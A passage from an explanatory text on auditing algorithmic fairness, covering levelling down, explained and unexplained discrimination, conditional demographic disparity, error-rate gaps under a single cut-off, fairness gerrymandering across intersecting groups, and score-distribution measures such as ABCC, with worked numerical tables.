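Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, reply that someone can test for equality between groups without being an egalitarian. In their example, six people earn between €10 and €60 an hour. In one arrangement, group A earns 10, 30 and 50 and group B earns 20, 40 and 60. In the other, group B earns 10, 20 and 30 and group A earns 40, 50 and 60. Someone who cares only about the worst-off person has no reason to prefer either arrangement, because that person earns €10 in both. But in the second, group B has the three lowest wages, which suggests that something is holding that group back. On this view, a gap between groups is evidence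 that an imperfect system's failures fall unfairly on one of them, whatever the ideal distribution would be.

This is a good reason to measure the gap, but it doesn't make levelling down harmless. Hertweck and colleagues accept that a developer who enforces equality can lower every group's rate. They leave open whether a minimum rate for every group is enough, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a gap between rates of 90% and 100% is unjust when 90% meets the need.

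Goethals and colleagues, including Mittelstadt and Russell, qualify the original objection. They prove that when the number of places is fixed, minimizing the worst-off group's harm makes the groups' harms equal. If one group still had a higher rejection rate, the employer could lower it by giving that group an interview from the other. With 760 interviews, levelling up therefore gives the same result as statistical parity, a selection rate of about 0.51 in each group. Taking 53 interviews from group A would be levelling down in the objectionable sense if they went unused, but here group B receives them.

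So an audit of a modified classifier should include each group's rate before and after the change, and the total number of selections. With those figures, readers can tell apart the three changes in the table, which they can't do from the gap alone.

### Gaps that another characteristic explains

A gap can also arise because the groups apply for different things. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders imagine a university with two programmes, where most women apply to medicine and most men to computer science.

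| | Medicine | Computer science | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who apply | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Women's acceptance rate | 15% | 35% | 19% |
| Men who apply | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Men's acceptance rate | 25% | 45% | 41% |

With men as the reference group, the statistical parity difference is −0.22. Part of this gap exists because medicine accepts fewer applicants of either sex. The unexplained difference, which removed the effect of qualifications in the hiring example, can remove this part too. For each level e of the explanatory characteristic, here the programme,

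r(e) = (A's selection rate at e + B's selection rate at e) / 2

explained difference = sum over all e of (B's share at e − A's share at e) × r(e)

unexplained difference = statistical parity difference − explained difference

The average acceptance rates are 0.20 for medicine and 0.40 for computer science. The explained difference is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.20 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.40 = −0.12, which leaves −0.10 unexplained. If women and men had both been accepted at rates of 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science, the overall gap would have been −0.12 and the unexplained difference zero.

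The formula uses a simple average of the two groups' acceptance rates rather than the programme's actual rate, because Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that bias raises men's rate by about as much as it lowers women's, so the fair rate lies halfway between. Medicine's actual rate is 17%, partly because most of its applicants are women, whom it treats more harshly. Using the actual rates of 17% and 43% would count some of that treatment as the programme's selectivity and shrink the unexplained difference from −0.10 to −0.06.

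The overall gap can also reverse. Suppose the acceptance rates stay the same, but 800 women apply to computer science and 200 to medicine, while 200 men apply to computer science and 800 to medicine. The university then accepts 31% of women and 29% of men, a difference of +0.02. Women are still 10 percentage points less likely to be accepted in each programme, so the unexplained difference remains −0.10. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox.

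In the best-known real case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study in 1973. But women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into, and an analysis that took departments into account found a small, statistically significant bias in women's favour.

A developer who removes the whole gap in such a case creates a new one between comparable people. Žliobaitė and colleagues applied two methods that equalize overall rates to the Adult income data, in which women work an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. The methods removed the overall gap, but the resulting classifiers favoured women over men who worked similar hours. The researchers therefore modified both methods to change labels or resample records separately at each level of the explanatory characteristic.

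### Conditional demographic disparity

A related measure compares the people a classifier selects with those it rejects. Group B faces demographic disparity if it makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the selected. Conditional demographic disparity applies the same comparison to people who share some chosen characteristics, such as applicants to the same programme. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes this conditional measure as a minimum standard for statistical evidence when someone challenges an automated system under European discrimination law.

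In the table above, women are 82% of the applicants rejected by medicine and 71% of those accepted, a disparity of 0.11. In computer science they are 23% and 16%, a disparity of 0.07. SageMaker Clarify combines these disparities into one number by averaging them, weighted by the number of applicants to each programme. The result is 0.09, compared with 0.26 when the auditor ignores the programmes.

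The measure always agrees with the difference in selection rates about which group is behind, but not about how far. If g is group B's share of the applicants and s is the overall selection rate, then

disparity = (SR of A − SR of B) × g(1 − g) / (s(1 − s))

The groups' acceptance rates differ by 10 percentage points in both programmes. The ratio shows a larger disparity in medicine only because medicine accepts a smaller share of applicants. An auditor who compares programmes or employers should therefore also report the difference in rates at each level.

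### Who decides what counts as an explanation

Both measures require someone to choose the explanatory characteristics. Žliobaitė and colleagues ask for a characteristic that differs between the groups and gives objective information about the outcome, and they leave the choice to the law or to experts. A characteristic can have both of these statistical properties without being a legitimate explanation. In the Adult data, family relationship explains much of the income gap between women and men, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely records a person's sex.

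Working hours look like a better explanation, and Žliobaitė and colleagues consider them perfectly valid for income. Someone might still object if the employer offers women fewer hours, because the formula would then count one form of discrimination as a legitimate explanation for another. The same would happen if a university steered women towards medicine.

In the US case *Griggs*, comparing only workers with the same schooling and test results would have removed much of the gap between Black and white workers, but the Supreme Court did not accept the schooling and test requirements as a justification. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* similarly leaves it to the judge to choose which characteristics to hold equal, because European courts decide what equality requires in the context of each case.

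Žliobaitė and colleagues call the unexplained part "bad" discrimination, and *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013) calls it "illegal". The arithmetic doesn't establish either label, because the auditor may have no record of a legitimate reason for an unexplained gap, and the reason that explains a gap may be one a court would reject.

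Auditors should choose which characteristics to adjust for before they see the results, and give a reason for each. They should also report the gap with and without the adjustment. Someone free to search through dozens of characteristics can usually find one that makes a gap smaller, and each additional characteristic divides people into smaller groups.

### Error rates under one cut-off

Being qualified is the most obvious legitimate reason for selecting someone, and true positive rates compare only qualified people. Even so, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a gap in these rates need not be unfair, because the rates depend on how a group's members are spread between clear cases and doubtful ones.

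Suppose an employer can sort applicants into just two types, those with a 70% chance of being qualified and those with a 20% chance. It selects everyone whose chance is above 50%, whatever their group. The groups' base rates are 0.60 and 0.40, as in the hiring example.

| | 70% chance (selected) | 20% chance (rejected) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 people | 200 people | 560/600 = 0.93 | 240/400 = 0.60 |
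| Group B | 200 people | 300 people | 140/200 = 0.70 | 60/300 = 0.20 |

The equal opportunity difference is −0.23 and the false positive rate difference is −0.40, even though the employer makes the same decision for everyone with the same chance of being qualified. To raise group B's true positive rate to 0.93 without changing group A's, the employer would have to select about 233 people in group B who have a 20% chance of being qualified, while rejecting everyone in group A with the same chance.

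Error rates can differ between groups even when an employer applies the same standard to both, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. Whether the standard is the same depends on how the employer treats people close to the cut-off. Error rates also count everyone far from it, so they differ when the groups' risks are distributed differently.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the harm with data on defendants in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so a judge should detain anyone whose risk is at least 25%. Equalizing false positive rates would instead require cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, as its own discussion shows.) Judges would then detain some white defendants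 whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it. If most victims live in the same community as the offender, Black communities would bear most of the harm from those releases, so both groups could be better off with a single cut-off.

They also show that a lower false positive rate can result from worse predictions. They gradually discarded information that separates low-risk from high-risk Black defendants, which moved these defendants' estimated risks towards the average and put fewer of them above the cut-off. The groups' false positive rates became equal when the predictions for Black defendants were barely better than guessing. A change in policing can have a similar effect. If judges detain 100 of 400 defendants who would not reoffend, the false positive rate is 25%. If the police then arrest 100 more people who would not reoffend, and the judges release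 them, the rate falls to 20%, although nobody in the community is better off.

Many people seem to accept that differences between groups can justify unequal results. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents rated several options for a system whose accuracy might differ between two racial groups. When respondents learned of a 10% difference in accuracy, they gave the highest average rating to the option that matched it. When accuracy was equal or unknown to them, they preferred other options. The survey is evidence of what people think is fair, but it doesn't settle what is fair.

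The argument for a single cut-off assumes, among other things, that a given decision does equal harm in both groups. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model, the right cut-off is the harm of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If detention did 20% more harm in one group, that group's cut-off should be 30% instead of 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and add that limited places or effects on other people can also justify different cut-offs. They maintain that equal error rates would not be a good solution in those cases either.

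Another assumption is that the risk estimates are right. Biased labels or a missing variable can make them wrong for a whole group. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who used the same cut-off for both would hold women to a stricter standard.

The estimates also depend on which facts the developer chose to use, and comparing error rates is more useful here than Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. Suppose the employer in the table ignored whatever distinguishes the two types of applicant in group B. It would then give all 500 applicants the group's average chance of 40%, and reject every one. The estimates would still be correct on average, and the cut-off would be the same for everyone. But group B's true positive rate would fall from 0.70 to zero, which would be obvious to an auditor. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe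 a bank that discriminates in this way by judging applicants only by their neighbourhood. They use the example to show that calibrated scores can be unfair, but it also shows that a single cut-off can be unfair.

An auditor who finds a gap in error rates should therefore treat it as a reason to look further, and next compare applicants near the cut-off. If 60% of group A applicants just above it turn out to be qualified, compared with 80% in group B, group B faced the stricter standard. The auditor should also publish the distribution of scores in each group and ask whether the developer left out information that would have separated strong applicants from weak ones.

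### Exclusion of one combination

Equal selection rates by sex and by race don't guarantee equal rates for every combination of the two. The classifier in this example selects 40% of 1,000 applicants.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 of 100 (0%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| White | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 500 (32%) | 280 of 700 (40%) |
| All | 120 of 300 (40%) | 280 of 700 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

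Both statistical parity differences are zero and both impact ratios are 1, although the classifier rejects every Black woman.

Kearns and colleagues called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, Black men, Black women, white men and white women are equally common. The classifier selects all the Black men and all the white women but nobody else, so it selects half of each sex and half of each race. The problem can also arise unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up study that found that common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfy the requirement for each characteristic separately but leave large gaps for combinations of characteristics.

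The obvious remedy, checking every combination of characteristics, is difficult because the number of groups grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, a group's definition can specify yes, specify no or leave out each one, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups. With 20 characteristics there are about 3.5 billion. Many contain few people or none, and chance alone would produce thousands of apparent disparities.

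Kearns and colleagues instead let the auditor specify a family of groups, such as all those that a simple rule can describe, and search for the one with the worst violation. They measure a violation by multiplying the group's share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. This stops tiny groups from dominating the search, but it also weakens their protection. Black women in the table are 10% of applicants and their gap is 0.40, so the violation is 0.04, and a tolerance of 0.05 would accept a classifier that selects none of them.

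Finding a group that a classifier treats differently is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard machine learning problem in which a program looks for a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance. Suppose a classifier selects half of all people. If it selects one group less often, knowing who belongs to that group helps predict its decisions. Conversely, a simple rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group that the classifier treats differently. No efficient method is likely to solve every such problem, but ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules in practice.

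A developer can use the same search during training. Kearns and colleagues set up a game between a Learner and an Auditor. The Learner looks for an accurate classifier, and the Auditor finds the group that the current classifier treats worst and adds a penalty for it. If both can solve their learning problems, the game converges to the most accurate mixture of classifiers that meets the requirement for every group in the family.

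An auditor who can't run such a search should at least tabulate the combinations that are important in law or in the history of the field, with the number of people in each. In the example above, the table's four cells would have been enough.

### Gaps at other cut-offs

Finally, a single gap can hide how the disparity depends on the cut-off, for example when a model gives people in group A many high and many low scores while most of group B scores in the middle.

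| Score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 30% | 10% |

At a cut-off of 0.50, the classifier selects half of each group and the statistical parity difference is zero. At 0.75 it selects 30% of group A and 10% of group B, a difference of −0.20. At 0.25 the difference is +0.20.

Some measures use the whole range of scores. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes two. The area between the cumulative curves, or ABCC, starts from the share of each group that scores below a given value, takes the absolute difference between the two shares, and adds it up over all scores from 0 to 1:

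ABCC = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx

The ABCC is the average size of the statistical parity difference over all cut-offs, because one minus F(x) is the selection rate at a cut-off of x. It is 0.10 if scores are evenly spread within each band of the table. The area between the density curves (ABPC) replaces F with the density f, which shows how concentrated each group is at a particular score. The ABPC ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that do not overlap, and is 0.80 here.

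The ABPC ignores how far apart the two groups' scores are. If all of group A scored very close to 0.50 and all of group B very close to 0.52, the ABPC would be 2, its worst possible value, while the ABCC would be only about 0.02. The ABCC is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the difference in selection rates.

Simpler summaries can miss gaps at individual cut-offs. Both groups in the table have an average score of 0.50, so the standardized mean difference that credit analysts use is zero. *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) uses the AUC, which in this setting is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is meant to indicate parity, but the AUC here is 0.5 because the gaps at high and low cut-offs cancel out. In the paper's experiments, strengthening the fairness setting changed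 the AUC and the gaps at individual cut-offs in much the same way. The AUC works well when one group tends to score lower throughout, but not when the curves cross.

A developer can also aim for equality between groups at every cut-off. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) points out that statistical parity holds at every cut-off if the groups have identical score distributions. For equalized odds to hold at every cut-off, the groups' distributions have to match among people whose true label is positive and, separately, among people whose true label is negative.

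When base rates differ between groups, calibrated scores cannot have identical distributions. In the hiring example, they would have to average 0.60 in group A and 0.40 in group B. An employer therefore could not have both equal selection rates at every cut-off and scores that mean the same thing in both groups.

Most auditors do not need equality at every cut-off, because an organisation uses only part of the range. They can plot the difference against the cut-off and average it over the cut-offs the organisation might realistically choose. In the example, an employer that will always set its cut-off between 0.60 and 0.80 has an average difference of −0.15. The average over the whole range is 0.10 in size, but it includes cut-offs this employer will never use, some of which favour group B.
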